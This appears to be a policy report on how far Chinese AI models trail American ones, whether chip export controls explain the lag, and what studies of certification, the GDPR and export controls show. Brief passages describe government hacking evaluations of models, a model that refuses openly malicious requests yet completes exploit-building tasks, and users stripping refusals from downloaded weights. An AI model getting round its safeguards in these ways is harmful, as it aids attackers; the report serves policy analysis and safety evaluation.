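The best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Other estimates of the gap range from a few weeks to about eight months, sometimes for the same model. The estimates differ mostly because they use different tests.

### How to turn test scores into months

No single test covers everything a model can do, so evaluators combine the results of many. Epoch AI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) both borrow a method from school exams called item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. In CAISI's version, a model of ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability

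p = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

A model solves a task half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The evaluators estimate the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results together, which puts every model on one scale.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. It scored 800 points, against 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

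Epoch AI converts scores into a lag by taking the best Chinese score on each day and finding the last day when the best American score was no higher. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and no Chinese model beat it until May 2024, so the lag reached 14 months. The lag shrinks when a better Chinese model comes out, then grows by a day each day until the next improvement, so a measurement from the week of a Chinese launch makes the gap look unusually small. CAISI reduces this problem by fitting a trend line to each country's leading models.

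| Measure | Date | Gap | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index | 2023–2025 | Seven months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Many benchmarks combined |
| Arena ratings in Stanford HAI's AI Index | March 2026 | 2.7% | Users' votes |
| CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 | April 2026 | About eight months | Nine benchmarks, two of them held out from the public |

### Why the measures disagree

Arena is a website where people type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A percentage gap between the ratings based on these votes is hard to interpret because the zero point is arbitrary. If the leading model had 1,500 points, a rival 2.7% lower would have about 1,460, and voters would prefer the leader only roughly 56% of the time. But people mostly vote on questions that both models can handle, and they can't reliably judge an answer they don't understand,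 so they can like a model nearly as much as its rival even if it is much worse at hard problems.

Other percentages have a similar weakness. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Converting such a figure into months requires knowing how fast the leading models' scores are rising.

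How far DeepSeek V4 trails American models depends on which benchmarks are used. It performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, but on CAISI's tests it was closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old. In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 scored 96–97% on public mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

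Developers can train on public test questions, either deliberately or because the answers are widely posted online. Easy tests also hide differences between models, since no model can score above 100%. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks before it saw the results. This matters because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, and a sceptic might suspect it of picking tests that make Chinese models look weak.

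In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that ranks models, replaced its index with one that gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or hidden answers. The leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best American model by 3 points on the old index and by 12 on the new one. The new tests are also harder and include more science, so secrecy explains only part of the change. Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored highest of any model on one test of coding agents, at 67%, but it scored 34% on scientific research tasks, where the leader scored 63%.

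### Models released since July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that Kimi K3 had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*.

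Later tests supported a more modest conclusion. scaling01 estimated how far Kimi K3 trails on two indexes. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI jointly tested its hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

| Test | Result for Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Web-page design, by users' votes | Ahead of the best American models |
| Artificial Analysis's index at the time | 1.2–1.6 months behind |
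| Epoch AI's index, as scaling01 estimated it | 4.4–5.3 months behind |
| Very hard mathematics | Below an American model seven months older |
| Attack on a simulated company network | 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leaders |
| Taking full control of a target program | 0 of 41 tasks, against 20 for the leaders |

Moonshot's launch material reported that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8, which had come out seven weeks earlier, on 30 of 35 benchmarks. None of the benchmarks covered hacking, biology or chemistry. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi guessed that the model was six months behind overall, and at least four months behind.

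The lag in hacking has been fairly steady since the spring. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The strongest of them was GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put its lag at four months in hacking and six overall. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's October model matched a June model from Anthropic on three new simulated networks, a gap of about four months.

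In general rankings, by contrast, the gap widened in the autumn. By 8 December the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, had 47 points on Artificial Analysis's new index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, according to 虎嗅网's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a column on the Chinese business site Huxiu. The column compares this 18-point gap with a 4-point gap in January, but the January figure comes from the old index. On the new index, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in six weeks, after all three leading American developers released new models, and a single good Chinese release could reverse much of that increase.

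The results of broad tests in 2026 best fit a lag of four to eight months. Chinese models have caught up in web design and some coding but are further behind in difficult mathematics and science.

### What the lag says about chip controls

The formula predicts a lag of just under nine months if the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and about six months if it has five times as much. The measured lag is close to these figures or a little shorter, so the compute gap could explain the whole lag.

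However, the controls account for only part of that compute gap. Judging by chip counts, they add about two months to the lag. DeepSeek V4's lag was two months on one set of tests and eight on another, so no current measure is precise enough to detect an effect that small. Epoch AI's index also lacks a baseline from before the controls, because it starts in 2023 and the controls began in October 2022. The lag shortened after early 2024 while Washington was tightening its rules, which is hard to present as a success. It doesn't prove the controls failed, though, because Chinese companies were still using chips they had bought earlier.

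Comparing companies is more precise than comparing countries. 虎嗅网 cites an estimate that by the end of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic will each have five times as much compute as ByteDance's research team and more than 36 times as much as DeepSeek. For a ratio of 36, the formula predicts a lag of 13.5 months. DeepSeek V4 was only about eight months behind, though the ratio was probably smaller when DeepSeek trained it.

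If effective compute grows 24-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 6.4-fold gap in effective compute, and a four-month lag to a 2.9-fold gap. A company with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore need an extra 1.6-fold gain in efficiency to stay seven months behind, or a 3.5-fold gain to stay four months behind.

### Rival explanations

Even without export controls, much of the compute gap would exist because Chinese AI companies have less money to spend. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Z.ai's revenue that year was $105 million, about 2% of what OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Z.ai could not have funded a frontier programme from its sales even if Nvidia had been allowed to sell it any chip. This shortage of money may be easing, because investors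 valued Z.ai at $65 billion by July 2026, up from $7 billion in January. If Chinese companies can now raise the money, export controls will explain more of the gap.

Better algorithms could let a company with few chips keep up. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. About 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. Chinese developers have access to nearly a hundred times as many, so they have enough for a final training run of this size. But finding better algorithms takes many experiments, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research. His statement therefore weakens the case that chip controls can stop China from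 training a strong model, but not the case that they slow its research.

DeepSeek is the usual example of a company using scarce compute efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that its R1 model, released in January 2025, took a tenth as much training compute as OpenAI's o1, although the figure for o1 is speculative. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking came within about two points of xAI's Grok 4 on Epoch AI's scale with roughly a hundredth of the compute, but Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

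It is harder to say whether scarcity itself produces efficiency. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to try risky designs that save compute, and a failed experiment costs it far less than it would cost a frontier company with training runs many times larger. But a developer also needs chips to find out which designs still work at scale. The most important innovations, including modern language models and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google, which had plenty of chips.

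Price comparisons are also inconclusive. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, and in AISI's network attack test, a full run cost about $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 and $85 with an earlier Claude model. In December, however, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 and scored 15 points higher. Chinese models are often cheap, but American companies have found ways to save compute too. Prices also depend on how much profit the seller wants.

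Open publication helps followers because they can skip the leader's failed experiments. Several companies built reasoning models within months of o1, and a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run. American companies also read Chinese papers and download Chinese models, so Epoch AI doubts that copying alone makes up for a tenfold compute gap.

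Distillation, in which a follower trains its model on a stronger model's answers, favours the follower more clearly. DeepSeek did this openly, using its R1 model to train smaller ones. One with 32 billion parameters scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science, against R1's 72%, while one with 1.5 billion scored only 34%. About 4 billion tokens, or pieces of text, can be enough for distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs, and Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens that way. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold, which would cover the 3.5-fold gain needed for a four-month lag.

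Distillation may also explain Kimi K3's uneven results, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests for its weakness in hacking. A model trained on another model's answers learns the skills those answers contain, and American companies block many answers about hacking. Moonshot denies copying and credits its own designs for attention and optimisation, according to 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. The column also notes that Kimi K3.1 Pro improved on Kimi K3 after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. This is fair evidence that Moonshot can make progress without distillation, but not that it could have reached Kimi K3's level without it. Between late October and early December, the best Chinese score on Artificial Analysis's index rose by one point and the best American score by seven. If that continues for a year,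 the chip shortage or the defences are probably having an effect.

Talent is a poor explanation for why China's AI trails by so little. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs, and most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Skilled staff help DeepSeek and Moonshot, but the American companies have at least as many.

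The most likely explanation is that the compute gap, which comes from both money and export controls, keeps China behind, while distillation and published research keep the lag short. How much each factor contributes is uncertain. Epoch AI also expects American companies to gain more from using their best models in their own research, which could lengthen the lag even if the ratio of American to Chinese chips stayed the same.

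### A stable lag can hide a growing danger

A lag measures only relative position, so it does not show whether the frontier moved more slowly, or more safely, than it would have without controls. In AISI's hacking tests, both countries' models became more dangerous at about the same rate between July and December 2026. The lag barely changed, but the best open-weight model went from failing partway through most simulated attacks to matching Claude Mythos 5.

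Public measures of China's lag count only from a model's release, so longer testing before release can make the American lead look smaller. Anthropic's employees were using its Mythos Preview model by 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected outsiders got access. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing by American companies may hide about a month of their lead. If those companies tested every model for another two months, the measured lag would shrink by roughly two months, though AI would probably be safer.

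### What open-weight release does to controls and rules

Nearly all the leading Chinese models have been open-weight, while the leading American ones are closed, so the gap between Chinese and American models is similar to the gap between open-weight and closed models. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been four months behind closed ones on average since January 2026.

People in other countries can download a published model without an export licence. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on rented American chips. Chip controls can still limit how many copies a buyer runs, but one copy needs relatively few chips. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100s. Export controls that aim to hold a country to a few million chips can't keep 35 of them from a criminal group or a small government. The developer has already paid for the expensive training,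 so a country under embargo pays only to run the model. CAISI reported a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models as early as September 2025.

Releasing a model's weights also removes most of the tools that safety rules rely on. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Nobody can recall the copies of Kimi K3. Under the G7 code, developers should watch for misuse after release, but Moonshot can do this only on its own servers. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. Users who run the model themselves can also strip out its refusals.

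The remaining measures are those a developer takes before publication, such as testing, removing a dangerous skill or keeping the parameters private. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the parameters. AISI's later result suggests that the model kept much of its hacking ability, although attacking a network requires skills besides writing exploits. A rule on open-weight models would have to set a limit before release and specify who checks it, and current international instruments do neither.

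Open release has benefits. Hospitals and companies can keep their data on their own machines, no foreign government can switch the model off, and researchers can study its parameters, as AISI's staff do. For dangerous skills, AISI treats the lag as warning time. Defenders can use this time to find and fix flaws with the best closed models before anyone can download a model of similar ability. If chip controls added two months to the lag, defenders would have two more months for this work. This is the most direct way the controls could make AI safer, and it depends on banks, hospitals and software companies making the repairs in time.

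## Company statistics: the effects of certification, data law and export controls

Many companies have earned ISO certificates, come under privacy law or lost customers to export controls, and economists can often estimate the effects by comparing them with similar companies that haven't. Counts of chips and comparisons of models can't show what would have happened without a rule or restriction, because there is only one China and there are only a handful of frontier developers. The best of the company studies, none of which measures the safety of an AI system, suggest that certification modestly improves compliance with the law and that export controls cost American suppliers a good deal of money.

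### How the comparison works

Suppose a new export control stops an American company from selling to one of its Chinese customers. Demand is growing, so the company's yearly sales still rise from $100 million to $110 million. Sales at a similar company with no restricted customers rise from $100 million to $120 million. If both would otherwise have grown equally, the control cost the first company $10 million in yearly sales, or about 8% of what it would have sold. Looking only at the first company would have shown a gain. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it subtracts one company's change from the other's.

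The method works only if the two companies would have changed in the same way without the export control. Researchers can check whether the companies followed similar trends beforehand, and usually pick comparison companies of the same size and industry. But certification is voluntary, and the companies that seek it may already have been improving faster than the rest.

A rule can also affect the comparison group. Suppose the second company made $5 million of its sales to other Chinese customers that the first had dropped out of caution. Without the export control, both companies would have sold $115 million, so the true loss is $5 million, half the study's estimate.

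### What older certificates changed

The first companies earned certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, only about two years ago. ISO 14001, which covers environmental management, and ISO 9001, which covers quality management, have longer records. Like the AI standard, both require an organisation to set up procedures but not to reach a particular result.

*Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) studied 3,709 American plants subject to air-pollution law, of which 151 held an ISO 14001 certificate by the end of 2001. In 2000 and 2001, the certified plants were out of compliance with that law 11.4% of the time, and the others 12.5%.

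That gap is small, but the two groups weren't alike. Plants that had broken the rules about half the time in the mid-1990s were nearly twice as likely to seek a certificate as plants that had always obeyed them or always broken them. Potoski and Prakash therefore estimated each plant's chance of getting certified from its past violations, inspections, size, emissions and neighbourhood, and adjusted the comparison to account for it. After this adjustment, a certificate reduced the time out of compliance by 7.7 percentage points, or about four weeks a year. The margin of error runs from about 1 to 14 points.

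Most of the estimated effect therefore comes from the correction, which is the study's main weakness. The correction assumes that a plant's emissions affect its compliance only by changing its chance of seeking a certificate. Potoski and Prakash defend this assumption by arguing that American air law mostly regulates equipment and record-keeping, not the amount a plant emits. But a badly run plant might well emit more and break more rules. The finding holds without that assumption, but it then depends on the assumed shape of a statistical distribution. The study also counts some months before certification as certified, because some plants earned their certificates partway through the two years.

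Potoski and Prakash suggest that ISO 14001 works because its procedures catch violations that managers didn't know about and its outside audits make deliberate violations harder. Certification cost $25,000 to more than $100,000 per plant. Other voluntary programmes did worse. Earlier research found that Responsible Care, a chemical-industry programme, didn't reduce its members' pollution, and that electric utilities in a government climate programme cut carbon dioxide no more than utilities outside it. In a later paper, Lim calls the literature on voluntary programmes inconclusive, but cites a study that linked ISO 14001 to lower air pollution at American electronics plants.

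The evidence on ISO 9001 is mostly about business outcomes. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared California companies that adopted the standard with similar ones that didn't, using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 companies. The adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, jobs and pay. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not. Companies that expect to grow have more reason to pay for a certificate, and matching on past records can't fully correct for plans known only to managers.

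The commercial benefit of certification probably carries over to AI, because business customers already ask cloud companies for certificates and a supplier without one may lose the sale. The benefit for legal compliance should carry over where a law sets clear duties and someone checks that companies meet them. A company that sells hiring software in Europe, for example, might use a certified management system to find gaps in its compliance before the AI Act's high-risk duties begin in December 2027. Certification can't offer frontier developers the same help with dangerous capabilities, because no law limits those capabilities.

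Audits may also miss more in AI than in manufacturing, because a developer may release several models between annual audits, while a factory can run the same equipment for years.

Even if a certificate reduced violations, the effect would be hard to detect among frontier developers because there are so few of them. If five of ten developers held one, and their compliance varied as much as that of the American plants, the certificate would have to cut violations by about 37 percentage points before a simple comparison could distinguish its effect from chance. That is almost five times the effect Potoski and Prakash found.

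### What the GDPR did to apps

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is much stronger than a voluntary standard. A company that breaks it can be fined up to 4% of its annual revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. By April 2022, European authorities had imposed 1,054 fines worth more than €1.6 billion, including €225 million for WhatsApp. The law's effects, both good and bad, are therefore a rough upper limit on those of a voluntary data standard with similar requirements.

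*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) gives the largest estimate of the harm from the GDPR. It tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect in May 2018, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell by nearly as much, so some of the missing apps would have found users. Using a model of the app market, the paper estimates that the law would eventually reduce the benefit to consumers by 32%.

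The main weakness is the lack of a proper comparison group. The GDPR applies to any company that handles the data of people in the EU, wherever the company is based, so Janßen and colleagues had trouble finding apps it didn't affect. Their estimate therefore relies heavily on the timing.

A response from the University of Oxford (2022) suggests that Google's own removal of apps may explain the timing instead. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove apps built for old versions of Android from its app store, the first such clean-up in the store's ten-year history. It was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, lost about 8% of its apps before the law took effect and 10% afterwards.

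The Apple figures undermine the claim that the GDPR removed a third of all apps, because the law covered Apple's developers too, but they don't show that it had no effect. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German app developers, and one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs. One in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had left the business, so it may understate the damage. Even so, if one developer in seven removes an app, the store probably loses far less than a third of its apps. Google's clean-up can't easily explain why fewer new apps became popular, though the Oxford response points out that Google changed its search and review systems around the same time.

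There is less evidence on whether the law achieved its purpose. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive after it took effect, but part of the decline continued an earlier trend. They also cite two studies which found that websites at first shared less of their visitors' data with other companies, but later moved back towards earlier levels. If companies facing large fines began sharing more data again, a voluntary data standard would probably need repeated audits to have a lasting effect.

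Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that well-designed rules often help innovation by reducing uncertainty. Much of the research behind this view concerns environmental rules, including a 2017 review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The app study suggests the opposite, but the size of the effect it found is too doubtful to settle the matter. It also covers mostly small products with little revenue. A fixed compliance cost that leads someone to withdraw a free flashlight app would hardly affect OpenAI, although it could matter to a small company that adapts an open-weight model for hospitals.

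### What export controls cost American suppliers

The US government restricts exports to particular foreign companies by putting them on public lists, the best known being the Entity List. The government added Chinese companies at different times, so researchers can compare American companies whose customers were listed with those whose customers weren't.

*Securing Technological Leadership* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a staff report from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, studies how export controls affected American suppliers from 2007 to 2022. Its main financial results use 655 American companies that exported to China, 126 of which supplied a customer placed on an export-control list. The paper compares each of the 126 with companies of similar size in the same industry, from three years before the listing to three years after. The share-price results cover 156 suppliers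 from 2010 to 2022 and measure how far their shares fell relative to what general market movements would predict.

| Measure | Change for affected suppliers |
|---|---|
| Share price, within 20 days of the announcement | Down 2.5% |
| Revenue | Down 8.6% |
| Employees | Down 6.6% |
| Operating profit | Down by 25% of its average |
| Capital spending | No significant change |

The fall in share prices cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion for all 156. The statistical uncertainty in the share-price response means the total could be about 40% higher or lower. Banks also lent the affected suppliers less and charged them more. Within three years, the suppliers hadn't found enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to replace the ones they lost. They also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably because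 they feared these customers would resell the goods or that Washington would restrict them next.

The results only partly support the argument, often made by critics of export controls, that lost sales leave American companies with less to spend on research. Suppliers had less cash and fewer staff, but they didn't significantly cut capital spending, and the main results don't cover research budgets.

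Crosignani and colleagues sometimes used the share-price response to decide which listings to study. When the US government listed several branches of the same Chinese company, they kept the first listing only if it had caused the supplier's largest fall in share price. This removed 17 of the 156 cases, mostly suppliers that the listing had barely affected, and so probably made the average damage look larger. Their results are similar but less precise when they include these cases.

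The sample also covers many products besides AI chips, and it ends just as the October 2022 controls began. Nvidia has since had more demand from other countries than it could meet, so it could usually find another buyer for a chip it couldn't sell in China. The losses in the study are a better guide to how controls affect companies that sell specialised parts to a few large Chinese customers.

After the American controls, listed Chinese companies lost American suppliers but added Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers didn't change significantly. Among 6,372 suppliers to Chinese companies, revenue also rose at non-American companies that supplied listed customers, and it rose more at those based in countries allied with the United States. This fits the theory of supply coalitions and is some of the best evidence that an American control loses much of its effect until allies match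 it.

### Research and patents in China

Export controls may also have led Chinese companies to invent more. Crosignani and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Han, Jiang and Mei, which found that the controls encouraged Chinese innovation that relied less on American technology. Such studies usually measure innovation by patents, and a company can patent a minor improvement as easily as a major one. A rise in patents is therefore weak evidence that Chinese companies have replaced the machines they can't buy.

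CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* compiled research spending from the accounts of the eight largest listed Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment. Their spending grew extremely fast from 2015, three years before Washington cut off ZTE and began the current period of chip controls. Growth slowed somewhat after 2021, but yearly increases stayed large. If the October 2022 controls had set off the boom, growth should have sped up after 2022.

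The data have no comparison group, however, and they leave out Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, which may be spending heavily on lithography. They also include some research on batteries and solar panels at Naura, one of the largest companies.

A good comparison group may be impossible to find, because the threat of controls changes the behaviour of companies that aren't yet under them. In 2019, when no significant American export control applied to it, the Chinese memory maker YMTC began a campaign to remove American technology from its factories. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on the campaign full time. A study that treated YMTC as unaffected would have underestimated the effect of American policy.

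### Toolmakers' sales and China's own machines

The three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, increased their sales in China for almost the entire period in which export controls were tightening. CSIS found that their revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, though the 2024 figures are partly a forecast. ASML and the leading Japanese companies also did better in China than elsewhere.

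These figures and the losses that Crosignani and colleagues found can both be right, because a company's sales can rise and still be lower than they would have been without the controls, as in the example of the two suppliers. Chinese factories were also buying machines early because they expected stricter controls, and in 2024 executives at several toolmakers described customers with large stocks. American toolmakers told CSIS that their growth in China would have been much higher if Chinese customers hadn't been replacing American machines where they could.

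The controls also seem to have moved work out of the United States. In 2016 the three companies' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times the value of US exports of such equipment to China, so nearly all of it came from American factories. By 2024 the ratio was 3.1, so at least two-thirds of their sales came from factories elsewhere. Some early controls applied only to goods shipped from the United States, and industry sources told CSIS that companies had moved shipments abroad to avoid them legally. KLA and Applied Materials are expanding in Singapore, and Lam Research built its largest factory in Malaysia. Lower costs may also have contributed, and these figures can't be used to separate the two causes.

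Chinese toolmakers have gained market share at home. CSIS's 2026 article *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives the more recent figures.

| Period | Chinese toolmakers' share of equipment sales in China |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 controls | 10–15% |
| 2023 | 9.6%, or 15% by another estimate |
| 2024 | 25% |
| 2025 | 35% |

The jump after 2023 is so large that the sources probably count the market differently. The share has probably still risen, and the 2025 figure is above the government's 30% target. The gains are greatest in etching and thin-film deposition machines, where Chinese companies now supply 40% of the market. Most of the gains are probably in equipment for older kinds of chip.

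CSIS has published two different readings of this growth. The 2026 article says the controls clearly sped it up. State funding since 2014 had persuaded few Chinese factories to buy local machines, and the prospect of losing foreign ones gave them a reason to. The earlier report agrees that the controls increased demand for local machines, but notes that they also cut Chinese toolmakers off from American parts and expertise. It adds that Chinese companies came to dominate solar-cell equipment without any American export controls. In chips, the difficulty of the technology predicted China's progress better than the strictness of the controls did.

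Stockpiling could also explain part of the increase. Suppose, using invented figures, that Chinese toolmakers sold $10 billion of machines in both 2024 and 2025, while foreign sales fell from $30 billion to $18.6 billion because factories already had machines waiting to be installed. The Chinese share would rise from 25% to 35% without any growth in Chinese sales. A 38% fall in foreign sales would be very large, so stockpiling is unlikely to explain the whole rise. Still, Chinese toolmakers' own sales are a better measure of their progress than their market share.

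The controls probably brought forward Chinese demand for local machines and made the most advanced of those machines harder to build. Neither CSIS publication has a comparison group that could show which effect is larger. Much may also depend on whether Chinese toolmakers can extend their gains in equipment for older chips to equipment for AI processors.

### Why so few studies measure safety

The research on certificates comes closest to measuring safety, because Potoski and Prakash counted violations of pollution law and Levine and Toffel looked at injuries. The GDPR research includes some evidence on privacy but concentrates on lost products and revenue. The research on export controls measures profits, suppliers, patents and market shares. It provides a good deal of evidence on what relative advantage costs, less on how much advantage the controls produce, and none on whether any developer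 became more careful.

One reason is that listed companies must publish their accounts and patent offices keep public records, but no government publishes a monthly record of each AI developer's safety failures. Potoski and Prakash could do their study only because American regulators had recorded whether each plant was obeying the law. An equivalent study of ISO/IEC 42001 would need comparable reports of harmful errors from companies with and without certificates.

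The AI Act may let researchers measure the effect of its high-risk duties, because these begin eight months earlier for stand-alone systems than for AI in regulated products. Researchers could compare errors and complaints in the two groups during those months. The comparison would be imperfect, since hiring software and medical devices differ in many ways and some companies will comply early. Regulators would also have to start collecting the figures well before the first duties begin in December 2027, because a difference-in-differences study needs earlier data on both groups.

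## Making access to chips or markets depend on safety rules

Countries that control chips or large markets could deny them to anyone who breaks a safety rule. In the restraint dilemma, such a penalty works only if it is large enough and depends on what the target does. The controls on China don't meet the second condition, because a Chinese laboratory can't regain access to chips by testing its models more carefully.

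No group of countries has yet tied chip supplies to the safety of AI models, so the evidence comes from analogies with other fields and technical feasibility studies, which are weaker than results from a working system. The EU's AI Act makes access to one large market depend on complying with its rules, but the EU has been able to enforce those rules for frontier models only since August 2026. The temporary American order on Anthropic's models came close to a safety condition, but officials never published the standard the company had to meet.

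### Public lists of countries with weak financial rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 founded in 1989, publishes 40 recommendations on stopping money laundering and terrorist financing. Assessors from other countries check each government's laws and how well it enforces them. If a country has serious gaps, the FATF puts it on a public "grey list" until it completes an agreed plan. A shorter "black list" names the worst cases, such as North Korea. The FATF can't fine anyone, but banks treat listed countries as riskier and may charge them more or stop dealing with them.

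The lists seem to cost countries money. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that grey-listing reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Listed countries often have other problems that drive investors away, so the estimate may be too high. Matthew Collin and colleagues (2016) used SWIFT payment records and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent as many as before.

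Governments respond to the pressure. The political scientist Julia Morse found in 2019 that listed countries adopted the FATF's rules on terrorist financing faster than unlisted ones. There is less evidence that the pressure reduces crime. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36% in 2012. But 97% of the 120 countries it had assessed had only low to moderate effectiveness at preventing money laundering in practice.

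For *Global Shell Games* (2014), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and sent more than 7,400 emails to firms that set up companies. Tax havens had been under pressure for years, and firms there followed the rules on checking customers' identity more often than firms in rich countries, including the United States. An AI regime could have the same weakness, because other countries would find it hard to penalise the United States, which has most of the frontier developers and controls much of the chip supply.

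### Trade limits in the ozone treaty

The 1987 Montreal Protocol limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators. Starting in 1990, its members could not import these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and starting in 1993, they could not export the chemicals to those countries. Members could exempt a country that met the limits without joining.

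The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade limits turned a restraint dilemma into something closer to a coordination game. Once most producers had joined, a country that stayed out lost suppliers and customers. The treaty also took effect only after countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so early members didn't risk restricting themselves while others did not.

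Trade limits were one of several reasons the Montreal Protocol succeeded. Chemical companies were already developing substitutes for CFCs. In 1990, members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries for the extra cost of switching, and China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler (1997) found that many countries had cut their CFC emissions before the treaty required it, which suggests that its first limits on CFCs demanded little change. But later amendments required a complete phase-out, and every UN member state eventually joined.

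The treaty also benefited from scientists' ability to detect a violation from air samples taken in other countries. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising, and a year later a second team traced 40–60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell. AI lacks this form of monitoring, because a large data centre's heat and electricity use don't reveal which model it is training.

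### Nuclear supply in return for inspections

The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, has 48 members. Since 1992, its members have agreed to supply reactors and fuel to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states only if those countries accept international inspections at all their nuclear sites.

The best evidence on nuclear penalties concerns American sanctions, not the group itself. Nicholas Miller (2014) found that after the United States made its threats credible in the late 1970s, countries that depended on it mostly stopped starting weapons programmes, and those that still started one had little to lose. A study that counted only imposed sanctions would miss most of the effect, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out.

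Supply controls have been less effective against determined countries. R. Scott Kemp (2014) found that several countries had built centrifuges for enriching uranium with small teams and fairly simple industry. India built its own reactors after suppliers cut it off. In 2008, at Washington's urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from its inspection rule after India agreed to open 14 of its 22 reactors to inspectors. The exemption brought more reactors under inspection, but it also showed that a strategic partner could get better terms.

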